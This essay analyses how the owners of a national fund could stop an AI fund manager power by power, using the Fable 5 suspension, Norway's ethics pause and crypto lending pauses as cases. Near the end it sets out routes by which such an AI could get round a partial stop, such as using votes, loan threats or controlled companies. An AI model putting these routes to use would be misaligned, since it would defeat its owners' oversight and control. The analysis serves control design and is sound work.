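The AI could become expensive to stop, even if nobody intended this, by earning high returns from contracts that only it could price. To prevent this, the owners could forbid it to sign a type of contract until the substitute manager had shown the ability to handle that type. The fund would give up some profit, but its owners would still be able to use the stop.

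### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, users lost access to two leading AI models within hours of a US government order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a small group of organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either model, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*.

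The government issued its order after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. The order was aimed at some users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. A request failed at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order, and returned an error message with instructions to switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

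This substitute was unusually well prepared. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could reach Opus 4.8 through their existing accounts. Opus 4.8 also regularly stood in for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes how the model answered questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

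Even so, a software project by a writer for the technology site ServeTheHome "stopped in its tracks" because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it, according to the site's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The writer had come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days.

The stand-in may also have had the same fault. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, presented this as evidence that the danger was minor. But if the government was right to worry, its order had removed one model and left customers with others that could do the same thing.

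Little is documented about what financial firms did during those 19 days. In April, JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and other large American banks were reportedly testing an earlier Mythos model in-house, and the White House was encouraging banks to use it to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face Complex Cyber Risks From Anthropic’s Mythos*. A bank that lost such a tool would find fewer security flaws for a while, but its customers could still pay their bills.

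Six days after the order, Crosman (2026) reported in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* that the bank had cut off access for its employees there. Goldman Sachs had made a similar move in April, so JPMorganChase may have had a reason other than the order.

Many banks would probably struggle to stop an AI themselves, let alone replace it. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, described a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so gains from such findings. After Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advised companies to check how deeply they had built AI models into their work and what they needed for business continuity. By October, US and European regulators were asking banks about AI agents and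 their plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by Constantin (2026) in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*.

Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter. The filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that customers of the big cloud services had to wait longer, and that some users reported worse performance within days. The owners of a national capital fund might likewise get back an AI that behaved differently from the one they had stopped, so they would have to test it before relying on it again.

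The withdrawal is weak evidence about stopping a long-serving AI fund manager, because hardly any business could have reorganised itself around a model in three days. An AI that had managed a country's loans for ten years would leave a much larger gap.

The order shows that someone other than an AI's owners can stop it. FIN's *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* describes the order as a regulatory kill switch that cut Britain off from the most advanced Claude models. A country that rented its fund's AI manager from a foreign company could suddenly lose access over a dispute it had no part in, so it would need a substitute even if it never meant to stop the AI itself.

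### Taking over another institution's basic functions

In the June 2026 speech that raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch, the Bank of England's Breeden also asked how financial firms might recover when their core systems fail. Should one institution be able to take over another's basic functions? Should the most important firms have to keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their systems quickly on empty machines? Breeden was thinking of cyberattacks and left the questions open, but a fund whose AI had been stopped would need similar arrangements.

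Breeden pointed to Ukraine as an example of one institution standing in for another. In late 2022, when Russian missile attacks were causing long power cuts, the country's central bank and its 14 most important banks spent more than a month planning a joint network called Power Banking. National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU-Initiated Joint Banking Network POWER BANKING Has Been Created* describes more than 1,000 branches with their own power supplies, backup communications, better cash deliveries and extra staff. During a blackout, customers of any bank could use these branches to withdraw cash, send money, exchange currency or ask for advice. They could also withdraw more than usual from any member's cash machines.

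The Power Banking network added 640 branches in one month and reached 40 per cent of all branches still open away from the fighting, according to the National Bank of Ukraine's *40% of Bank Branches Are Ready to Provide Financial Services to Clients*. When Chernihiv lost power in October 2025, the central bank's governor told reporters that all 33 of the city's Power Banking branches were operating (Interfax-Ukraine, *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv*, 2025). The network had 2,396 branches by then.

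The banks made the task manageable by offering only a few services. They handed out cash, which takes little judgement once a bank knows the customer's balance, but did not make new loans, which take a good deal. The banks were also doing work they did every day, and they still had their records and experienced staff even though they had lost electricity.

No comparable institution could take over from a national capital fund, but its owners could divide the work among ordinary banks. If 20 banks each agreed to administer a twentieth of the illustrative fund's loans, each would handle 30 billion in loans and 20 renewals a day. They would receive copies of the files in advance and renew every loan on its existing terms. The fund would still carry the losses, so the banks would need little capital of their own. But they would see the accounts of firms that borrow from their competitors, so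 the contract would have to bar them from using that information to win customers.

A separate fail-over system would suit the payments to citizens, which are simple and repetitive. Keeping it separate takes more than a second set of computers. Breeden's speech mentions the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted firms in 2024, and a standby machine with the same security software could have received the same update. Rebuilding on empty machines would remove software that an attacker or the AI had tampered with, but it would not correct a false debt in the fund's records.

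### Why substitutes decay, and what practice costs

A substitute that works when the owners hire the AI may not work ten years later. Danielsson warns that automation can remove junior jobs in risk and operations, which gradually weakens a firm's ability to oversee its systems. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a fund that gives all of it to an AI will eventually run out of people who could supervise the rest of its work. If a tenth of the 500 staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 175 will remain after ten years, and they will have spent that time watching the AI instead of doing the work themselves.

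New staff may be hard to find at short notice. Minutes of the AI Consortium's June discussion, published by the Bank of England, describe a shortage of AI skills in finance that includes governance and operational oversight as well as engineering.

Software decays too, as Knight Capital found when its long-unused Power Peg function was reactivated. A second AI can change even if its owners leave it alone. Members of the Consortium noted in February that vendors often update their models at short notice and that customers have limited control over this. A test that the standby passed in March may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform in September.

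The fund changes over time. The AI signs new kinds of contract, banks replace their payment systems, and authorized signatories retire. Any one of these small changes could leave the AI's substitute unable to make a payment.

Regular practice would expose these problems while the AI could still take over again. The cheapest form is a wargame, in which staff talk through an imagined stop. Consortium members favoured wargaming as a way to explore how AI systems might fail. A wargame would show whether staff agreed on who could approve a loan, but it wouldn't test whether the password worked.

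The fund could also have its staff decide a sample of loans and votes independently, without acting on the results, and compare their choices with the AI's. Four people could review 20 of the 400 renewals each day, at five loans each. This would keep them in practice and might reveal mistakes by the AI that nobody would otherwise notice.

Only a live handover tests everything. If the owners switched the AI off for one week every quarter and let people run the lending, those people would renew 16 billion of loans over 20 working days a year. If their mistakes cost an extra 1 per cent of that, the fund would lose 160 million. With the 75 million for staff, the total would be 235 million a year, which is less than one day's payments to citizens. The 1 per cent is a guess, but even if it were tripled, the total would be less than two days' payments.

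The first practice handovers would carry some danger, since missing a margin call during practice has the same consequences as missing one at any other time. The owners could begin with a single region's loans and keep the AI on standby. Later, they should choose the dates without telling the AI. Otherwise it might put its records in order beforehand, and the staff would learn only how to take over from a helpful AI. In a real emergency, the owners may be stopping the AI because it is no longer helpful.

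A week is also too short to show how staff would cope with a long stop, when firms begin to need new credit. A quiet week would not resemble the conditions in which the owners are most likely to stop the AI. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be least reliable in a financial crisis, because crises are rare and each differs from the last. People have little experience of crises either, so some of the wargames should combine a faulty AI with falling markets and a queue of firms asking for money.

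## Where do partial stops already exist?

A substitute operator has much less to do if the owners stop only the power that has gone wrong. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended one of its public fund's powers and left the others working. Several cryptocurrency lending programs have had separate stops for separate functions for years, and people have used them to halt one function while the rest kept running. No AI managed the Norwegian fund or the lending programs.

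### How Norway's fund excluded companies

Since 2004 Norway's fund has had ethical guidelines on which companies to avoid. Some cover products, such as tobacco, coal and certain weapons. Others cover conduct, such as gross corruption or contributing to abuses in war.

The Council on Ethics, a panel of five experts with a staff of nine, investigated companies and recommended which ones the fund should exclude or keep under observation. Norges Bank made the decisions. At the end of 2025, 115 companies were excluded on the Council's advice, according to the Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The bank had excluded another 65 on its own initiative because of their coal business.

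In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza. Later that month, the fund announced that it was dropping five Israeli companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had demolished houses in Gaza. The US government objected strongly (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*).

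Bloomberg Law's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared Caterpillar would become a "template" for selling technology shares worth as much as $230 billion. A UN expert had already named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on the Israeli occupation, and the Council was investigating several technology companies, according to the pensions magazine IPE. The fund's six largest shareholdings were all in technology and made up about a tenth of its value.

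On 4 November, Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 to suspend new ethical exclusions from the country's wealth fund (European Pensions, *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*). The Labour government needed conservative votes to pass it (Bloomberg Law, *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech*, 2025). ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament skipped the usual committee stage. The government issued temporary rules three days after the vote.

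### What the pause changed

The fund went on buying, selling and voting its shares, and existing exclusions stayed in force. The Council kept investigating companies, but it could only send Norges Bank its assessment of the risk, without recommending exclusion. Any recommendation that the bank had not yet decided on now counted only as information.

| | Before November 2025 | During the pause | Committee's proposal of October 2026 |
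|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Council on Ethics | Council on Ethics | Council on Ethics |
| What the Council sends the bank | A recommendation to exclude or observe | A risk assessment | A risk assessment |
| New exclusions | Norges Bank decides | None | Norges Bank decides, usually after trying to influence the company |
| What the public learns | Exclusions and the reasons for them | Nothing about new risk assessments | Exclusions and the reasons for them |

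During the pause, the Council could not recommend excluding any more companies. It could still recommend readmitting an excluded company, and would publish that advice as before, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

Norges Bank could still sell a company's shares. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) lists possible sales within the bank's ordinary mandate among the remaining tools, along with voting and talking to companies. The bank could therefore do much the same as exclude a company, but without publishing the Council's reasons. Suspending one power may simply lead an institution to use another that fewer people can watch.

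### Who gained and who lost

Stoltenberg argued that the pause protected the fund. Seven companies made up 16 per cent of its shares, and without them it could no longer follow the world market, which might raise its risk or lower its returns. This worry is reasonable because the government's budget depends on the fund. But the Council was still investigating the technology companies, and Norges Bank did not have to take its advice, so a $230 billion sale was far from certain.

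The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) warned that, under the pause, a company could be safe from exclusion just by being large enough. It cited Walmart, which the fund had excluded over labour and human rights. The centre credits a 15-year engagement for reforms at the company that led the fund to buy Walmart shares again in 2019. Cecilie Hellestveit, a lawyer who resigned from the Council within days of the vote, said that Norway had lost influence over ethical investing, according to *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026).

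The pause on exclusions also covered all of the roughly 7,200 companies in which the fund had invested, although Stoltenberg was worried about only a handful of giant ones. Parliament could have limited the pause to companies that each made up more than, say, 1 per cent of the fund. That would have prevented a huge sale and kept the ethical rules for the rest, but parliament would have had to admit that the largest companies had their own rules.

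The fund's holdings kept changing in value while exclusions were on hold. Bjørnar Moxnes of the left-wing party Rødt complained that the fund's Israeli shares had grown twice as much as the rest of its holdings in the first half of 2026. Wergeland and Lydersen point out that this came from rising prices, and that the fund had shares in fewer Israeli companies than in the summer of 2025. Nobody had decided to put more money into Israel, but people who wanted the fund to leave had lost their usual way of getting it to do so.

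Halting exclusions therefore favoured some people over others. Companies under investigation kept a large shareholder, and Norwegians kept whatever those shares earned. People who said the companies had harmed them could no longer hope for a public exclusion. If the owners of a national capital fund suspended only its voting, the effect would be similarly uneven, because somebody in each company would benefit from the missing vote.

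### The report of October 2026

A government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, the former central bank governor, delivered its review of the rules, NOU 2026: 11, on its deadline of 15 October 2026. Under the proposals described in NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the Council would assess the risks and Norges Bank would decide how to respond. The bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it if that failed.

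Under this change, the Council would not get back its right to recommend exclusions, so part of the temporary arrangement would become permanent. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee also thought financial concerns should sometimes outweigh ethical ones. When owners suspend a power in an emergency, the temporary arrangement may become the starting point for the new rules.

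Most of the argument since then has been about another proposal, to let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. A Green politician called it "completely crazy", and Labour relies on the Greens to pass its budget. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) explains that the report must go through a public hearing before the government makes a proposal. The pause lasts until a new framework is in place. It had already lasted more than 11 months when the report came out, and Gjedrem wants all the fund's tools available again soon.

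The committee met its deadline; no one has met a comparable deadline for Libya's frozen fund. But the deadline applied only to the report, so the pause could still last a long time if parliament cannot agree. The committee also recommended that Norges Bank plan and rehearse its response to conflicts that turn into wars, so it could act quickly without waiting for new rules.

### Lending programs that can stop one function

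A blockchain is a record shared by many computers. People can run programs on it that nobody can change except under rules written in advance. Two such programs, Compound and Aave, lend cryptocurrency. Depositors put their money into a common pool and earn interest. Borrowers take money out after pledging other cryptocurrency worth more than the loan.

If this collateral loses too much value, anyone can repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it protects the depositors, since the program has no way to pursue a borrower who fails to pay. No staff process loans by hand, so the designers have to write any emergency stop into the code beforehand.

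People who hold Compound's token, COMP, vote on changes to the program. In 2019 Compound's developers added a public waiting period of at least two days before any change took effect, so that users who disliked the change could withdraw their money first. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019), which reviewed the new code, explains that this waiting period would also have delayed an urgent response to a bug. Compound therefore created a "pause guardian" that could act immediately.

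The guardian can immediately suspend new deposits, new loans, transfers of deposits between users, and the seizure of collateral, which liquidation requires. It cannot stop people from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans. At first it could also lift its own suspensions, but Compound removed this power after the review. Now only the program's administrator can lift them, normally after the two-day wait.

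OpenZeppelin also found that a dishonest guardian could borrow heavily to make a risky bet and, if it went badly, suspend liquidation to avoid losing the collateral. Compound accepted this risk, presumably because a guardian may need to suspend liquidation if a bug in it would let thieves take everyone's collateral. OpenZeppelin found too that, in the original code, a guardian could block its own replacement by naming someone else before the new guardian had accepted. Compound fixed this by letting only the administrator appoint a guardian. The owners of a national capital fund should likewise give the AI no say in who can stop it.

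Functions that look separate may depend on each other. The reviewers found that if Compound used one of its own deposit tokens as the asset in another market, suspending transfers would also block withdrawals and repayments in that market. The developers had no plans to use the tokens this way. But a fund that sold shares each month to pay citizens would have the same problem, because a stop on trading would soon stop the payments.

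### Freezing and pausing on Aave

Aave has two levels of stop for the market in a particular asset, and its *Frozen Markets and Reserves* lists what still works under each.

| Function | Compound's original guardian | Aave, frozen | Aave, paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deposits | Can suspend | Stopped | Stopped |
| New loans | Can suspend | Stopped | Stopped |
| Withdrawals | Cannot suspend | Working | Stopped |
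| Repayments | Cannot suspend | Working | Stopped |
| Liquidations | Can suspend | Working | Stopped |

Freezing a market blocks new business but lets people finish what they have started. Pausing it stops everything, including loan repayments. In the second version of Aave, a lending program, a pause applied to every asset in the pool at once, so a fault in one minor currency could have locked up all the others. The third version can pause a single asset, according to the *Guide to Protocol Risk Controls* (2023) by Gauntlet, a company that advises such programs on risk.

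Compound's third version gave up some of the protection for people who want to withdraw their money. Compound's *Governance* describes five separate switches, one of which stops withdrawals. None stops borrowing alone, so the guardian can apparently block new loans only by blocking withdrawals too.

The guardian used this power in November 2025. A token called sdeUSD, which borrowers could pledge as collateral, had fallen to $0.86, but the program still valued it at $1.06. If the rules let people borrow 90 per cent of the listed value, for example, someone could have pledged a token worth 86 cents, borrowed 95 cents and never repaid the loan. On Gauntlet's advice, Compound suspended borrowing and withdrawals in three markets but still let people repay loans and add collateral.

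Withdrawals resumed in two of the markets about a day later, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*. That same day deUSD, the currency behind the token, fell from about $1 to less than 3 cents. The pause probably saved Compound's depositors from serious losses, but it also stopped them from withdrawing their money while the danger was growing.

### The payments that Compound could not stop

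Compound had a pause guardian in September 2021, but it could not stop a fault in a function it did not cover. Voters had approved a change to how Compound distributed COMP, the tokens it rewards users with, and no one voted against it. When the change took effect on 29 September, it introduced a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were owed.

Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that there were no controls to switch off the rewards and that any change would take seven days. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that he put the worst possible loss at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million. The delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, as Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains, but in this case it held up a fix for the faulty code.

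Within hours, a member of the community proposed suspending the rewards until the program could be repaired. About 87 per cent of the votes were in favour, but the proposer cancelled the plan on 6 October. The suspension would have broken several other companies' services that relied on claiming COMP automatically. A repair took effect instead on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. It let those services keep working and continued rewards for users the bug had not affected.

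By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 of the wrongly claimed COMP and still held about 200,000, according to Compound (2021). The total of about 363,000 was worth a little over $100 million at late-September prices. It was well above Leshner's worst case, apparently because more COMP had flowed in from the separate store that held most of the tokens. Compound had recovered 45 per cent of the wrongly claimed COMP, mainly by asking users to return it.

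The newsletter Tally described two ways to act faster. A program could give a small group the power to bypass the usual vote, as Aave did, or hold a quicker vote that needed a larger majority. Either would have saved several days. But the cancelled proposal suggests that stopping all the rewards faster might have caused other damage, because nobody had checked which other services depended on them.

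The owners of a national capital fund would face a similar choice if its AI began paying some citizens ten times too much. Stopping every payment would protect the money but cut off families who had been receiving the right amount. Repeating each citizen's last correct payment would stop the overpayments without cutting anyone off.

### Why debts and prices keep moving

A pause stops people from acting, but loans keep accruing interest and their collateral keeps changing price on other markets.

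Suppose a borrower on a program like Aave owes 70 against collateral worth 100, and others may liquidate the loan once it exceeds 80 per cent of the collateral's value. The program is then paused for a week, during which the collateral falls to 85 and the limit therefore falls to 68. The borrower needs to repay at least 2 but cannot during the pause. Interest at 10 per cent a year adds only 0.13, so the fall in the collateral's price matters far more. When the pause ends, a liquidator's software can seize the collateral within seconds, before the borrower can repay.

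Aave's third version can delay liquidations and block new loans after some network failures or faults in its price data, according to Gauntlet. This grace period gives the borrower time to repay or add collateral before liquidation.

Depositors bear the cost of this grace period. If the collateral falls to 65 during it, the collateral no longer covers the loan of 70, and depositors may lose 5. After a long stop, a national capital fund's borrowers would also need time to catch up before the fund treated them as in default.

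### Maker's full stop

Maker, another lending program, had a single stop for everything. Its users pledged cryptocurrency and borrowed Dai, a token meant to be worth $1. Holders of Maker's voting token, MKR, could trigger an emergency shutdown by a vote or by handing over 50,000 MKR, which the program destroyed. The prospect of losing that much MKR discouraged false alarms.

MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* describes what would happen after a shutdown. The program would fix a final price for each type of collateral and use the collateral to cancel borrowers' debts. Borrowers could take back any surplus immediately, but people holding Dai would have to wait before exchanging it for a share of the remaining collateral. Each Dai would get the same share whenever its owner claimed it, so nobody would gain by claiming first.

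After a shutdown of Maker, Dai holders might not get a full dollar for each Dai. If 100 million Dai were in circulation and the collateral left for holders was worth $95 million at the final prices, they would get 95 cents' worth of collateral per Dai. If that collateral lost another 10 per cent before they could sell it, they would be left with about 86 cents. Nobody could undo the shutdown, although Maker's supporters could launch a new version of the program.

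Maker, now called Sky, has retired this stop. A proposal from Sky (2025) disabled it by making the number of MKR needed to trigger it infinite, and Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* marks it as deprecated. This is only weak evidence against full stops, because the change was part of a move to a new voting token.

Sky also has ready-made partial stops. One blocks new borrowing against a type of collateral, another halts auctions, and others stop price updates or currency swaps. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the DSS Emergency Spells Smart Contracts* (2025) explains that once voters choose a stop, it takes effect without the usual delay, which was 48 hours in 2025. The auditors found that two stops covering many types of collateral at once would have failed completely if a single component did not support the command. Sky fixed this before anyone needed them. A fund that had to send the same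 instruction to 20 banks should check that one bank's broken connection would not stop the instruction from reaching the other 19.

### What would change for a fund that owns companies

Aave's freeze is close to the hold-and-maintain state described earlier, because it blocks new commitments and lets people meet existing ones. But a national capital fund could not copy it unchanged. Loans on Aave and Compound have no due date, so borrowers can manage without new loans as long as their collateral holds its value. The illustrative fund's loans come up for renewal every working day, so if a freeze treated each renewal as a new loan, sound firms would start to default within days. The fund's rules would have to count renewals, and credit it had already promised, as existing commitments.

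Allowing withdrawals and repayments during a partial stop would also help less with a national capital fund than with Compound. Compound was only the seventh-largest program of its kind in November 2025, so a depositor who distrusts it can withdraw and go to a competitor. A furniture maker that borrows from the national fund may repay its loan at any time, but that doesn't help if it has spent the money on timber and has no other lender.

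Users of a paused lending program can usually withdraw their money later, and the program has no equivalent of a shareholders' meeting to miss. A paused investment fund can miss a board election, and the company will not hold it again, even if the fund is its largest owner. Norway avoided this problem by letting its fund keep voting throughout the pause.

Compound's slow restart would suit some of the fund's powers better than others. If the owners had to wait two days to resume trading, hardly anyone outside the fund would notice. A two-day wait to restore credit lines would take up most of the time firms could go without them. Norway's pause could last a year without a crisis because no company needed a new exclusion to pay its staff.

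## Could trading, voting, lending and payments each have their own stop?

Norway could suspend new exclusions from its fund, and Compound's guardian could halt new loans, because other people or other parts of the program handled everything else. The owners of an AI fund manager could stop trading, voting, lending or payments alone only if they had kept the four powers separate from the start, instead of letting the AI run them all through one account. The design below is hypothetical, though ordinary investment funds already use most of its parts.

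### Separations that finance already uses

An ordinary investment fund usually keeps its shares with a custodian, most often a large bank, rather than with its manager. The custodian delivers or receives shares when the manager sends an instruction. If the fund dismisses the manager, the shares stay where they are and the custodian starts taking instructions from someone else.

EU law goes further for UCITS, the standard type of fund for the general public. Each UCITS needs a depositary, a custodian that also checks the manager. The depositary carries out the manager's instructions unless they would break the law or the fund's own rules. Better Regulation's *Article 6 Duties regarding the carrying out of the UCITS' instructions* (2016) requires it to have procedures to verify instructions and escalate breaches of the fund's limits. Better Regulation's *Article 10 Monitoring of the UCITS'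 cash flows* requires it to ensure that all the fund's cash is in accounts at a central bank or an authorised bank. The British version of these rules, in *Article 9 Cash monitoring*, requires the fund's side to keep the depositary informed about its cash accounts.

If an AI fund manager sent its instructions through a depositary, the AI would never hold any shares or money. The owners could stop its trading by telling the depositary to refuse its orders. This would work even if the AI kept sending orders, as Knight Capital's faulty program did.

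A depositary checks whether an instruction is lawful, so it would still carry out a ruinous purchase that broke no rule. It also leaves voting to the fund manager. In Britain, the FCA's *COLL 6.6A Duties of AFMs in relation to UCITS schemes* makes the manager responsible for the voting strategy and any conflicts of interest that arise from it.

Some funds separate voting from investing. The Thrift Savings Fund invests the retirement savings of US federal employees. Under govinfo's *Title 5*, its share funds must follow market indexes, and its board, executive director and members, along with other government agencies, may not vote the shares. The list doesn't mention outside investment managers. According to OpenJurist's *5 USC 8472*, the board can set policies and can remove the director for good cause with four votes, but it cannot choose the director's individual investments, except for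 government securities. The owners of a national capital fund could copy this last rule, since a person who can stop a power but cannot use it has less reason to invent an emergency.

Many firms also split the job of paying bills. One employee enters a payment and a second releases it, so neither can send money alone. An AI fund manager could enter a payment, and a person or a separate program could release it.

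### One stop for each power

| Power | What a stop suspends | What must continue | Default behaviour | Tolerable interruption | Substitute operator | What must be separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | New purchases, sales and hedges | Settling executed trades, answering margin calls | Hold all shares | Months, if existing contracts stay paid | The depositary's staff, for existing contracts | Trading login; cash and bonds for collateral |
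| Voting | The AI's votes, including any not yet counted | Attendance, so that meetings have a quorum | Fixed default votes | Until the next meeting, or one season with default votes | Several trustees | Voting login; list of coming meetings |
| Lending and reinvestment | New loans, changed terms, new projects | Renewals, agreed credit lines, promised instalments | Extend loans on existing terms; put spare cash in short-term government debt | A few days, or one to three months with extensions | Ordinary banks under contract | Copies of loan files; account for credit lines |
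| Payments | Changes to amounts or recipients | The monthly payment | Repeat last month's payment | A day or two past the due date, or about two months with a reserve | A paying agent | The agent's account and list of recipients |

A stop on voting has to cover votes that the AI has already sent. The fund can usually withdraw a vote until the company counts it, much as a trading desk can cancel an order waiting at an exchange. Once the meeting has elected a director, the result stands, like an executed trade.

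Separate logins are useful only if none of them can reset another. If the AI could use its trading login to request a new password for the voting system, the owners would have to cancel both logins to stop it from voting.

The money also needs to be kept separate, so that a fault in trading could not use up the cash that firms were expecting to borrow. Dividends would arrive in a collecting account that the AI could not draw on. A standing order would move fixed sums from there to the other accounts, starting with citizens' payments, followed by collateral, credit lines and trading. Any transfer above the fixed sums would need two approvals.

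### The paying agent

Payments are the easiest power to separate because they are simple. A bank or government office could act as paying agent and would hold two months of payments in its own account, which is 20 billion for the illustrative fund. The agent would take its list of recipients from the national population register, which the AI could read but not change, and pay everyone the same amount as last month. The AI could still propose a new amount each year. If the owners stopped its power over payments, the proposal would wait and the money would go out as usual.

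One month's reserve would give the owners little time if they stopped the AI just after a payment, before the standing order had topped up the account. The account would be empty, and people would go short at the next payday, nearly a month later. With two months' reserve, the agent would still have 10 billion for that payday, so the owners would have nearly two months before anybody went short.

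The reserve would not cost much. If it earned 2 percentage points less than the fund's other investments, the fund would give up 400 million a year, a little more than one day's payments to citizens.

An account holding 20 billion would attract thieves, and the AI might also try to use it. The agent should therefore be able to pay only people on the register, up to a fixed amount each, so that it could not send money to a company no matter who asked.

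Even so, the agent depends on money from elsewhere in the fund. If the AI still controlled the fund's votes and used them to reject every company's dividend, the reserve would run out after two payments, and later payments would fail even though the payment system still worked.

### Routes round a partial stop

Lending can also give the kind of control over a company that voting does. In Texas in 1977, three banks used a loan to settle who would run Farah Manufacturing, a clothing maker and the largest private employer in El Paso. The company's board had replaced William Farah as chief executive the year before. *State Nat'l Bank of El Paso v. Farah Mfg. Co.* (Court of Appeals of Texas, 1984) describes a $22 million loan agreement that allowed any two of the banks to treat a change of chief executive as a default if they thought it was against their interests.

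In March 1977 Farah probably had the support of three of the five directors for his return. On 22 March the banks wrote to the board that his return was "unacceptable" and that they would not waive the default. The next day the board chose another of its members instead. The threat worked without the banks having to carry it out. Witnesses disagreed about whether the banks had ever decided to call in the loan, and the banks did not want to bankrupt the company.

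A jury later found that the banks' conduct amounted to fraud, duress and interference, and set damages at about $18.9 million. The appeals court amended the judgment and upheld it. In *Lender Liability to Debtors*, Ebke and Griffin discuss the verdict as part of a wave of legal attacks on how banks treated troubled borrowers.

But borrowers cannot count on the courts to stop lenders from using loans to influence management. King & Spalding's *Fifth Circuit Concludes That Forced Change of Control Was Not The Product of Duress* describes a more recent case in which two banks gave a company 48 hours to hand authority over its management to a restructuring officer. The appeals court let the lenders use their rights under the loan as leverage, according to Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Holds Difficult Economic Circumstances Insufficient to Claim Duress*. That company had already defaulted, whereas Farah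 Manufacturing was up to date when its banks wrote to the board.

An AI that had lost its votes but kept its power to lend could still threaten every company that borrows from the fund. A board that expected to ask the AI to renew a loan in June would hesitate to ignore its views on directors in May.

An AI barred from trading could use its votes in the 60 per cent of every firm that it holds to elect directors who would spend their companies' cash on shares in other companies. If the country's firms hold cash worth 5 per cent of their market value, they have 250 billion, which is more than the whole stock market trades in 12 days. The directors could also get round a stop on lending by lending the cash to another company that the fund controls.

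The AI could do this without being hostile. If a program is instructed to raise the fund's stake in energy companies and its trading is blocked, it might vote to have a company it controls buy the shares instead.

American bank regulators have tried to block routes like these in an agreement with Vanguard, a large manager of index funds. Vanguard's funds together held close to 10 per cent of several banks, the level at which the FDIC generally presumes that an investor has control. The FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024) lets Vanguard hold up to 15 per cent without filing a formal notice and continue voting its shares. In return, Vanguard may not seek seats on a bank's board or try to influence its lending, dividends or mergers. It may not pressure a bank by selling shares or threatening to. Any business it does with a bank must be routine and on ordinary market terms.

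This list is useful for deciding what to block, but it is weak evidence that rules alone would be enough. Vanguard largely monitors itself. It audits its own compliance every year, hires an outside auditor every third year, and keeps minutes of its meetings with banks' managers and directors that the FDIC can request. The agreement also covers stakes too small to decide most votes, whereas a fund with a 60 per cent stake could control a bank through its votes alone.

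### Which stops must be linked

The next table lists how the AI could use each power to get the effect of another. A dash means there is no obvious route, assuming the accounts are separate and the paying agent can pay only citizens.

| Power still running | Route to trading | Route to voting | Route to lending | Effect on payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | | Sell or lend shares to a friendly investor, who votes them | Buy a firm's new bonds or shares | – |
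| Voting | Elect boards that buy and sell shares | | Elect boards that lend to other firms | Reject the dividends that fund the payments |
| Lending | Lend to investors on condition that they buy certain shares | Threaten to withhold credit | | – |
| Payments | – | – | – | |

The payments row is empty, so payments can continue whatever else the owners stop. The voting row has an entry in every other column, because an AI that kept its votes could eventually undo a stop on trading, lending or payments.

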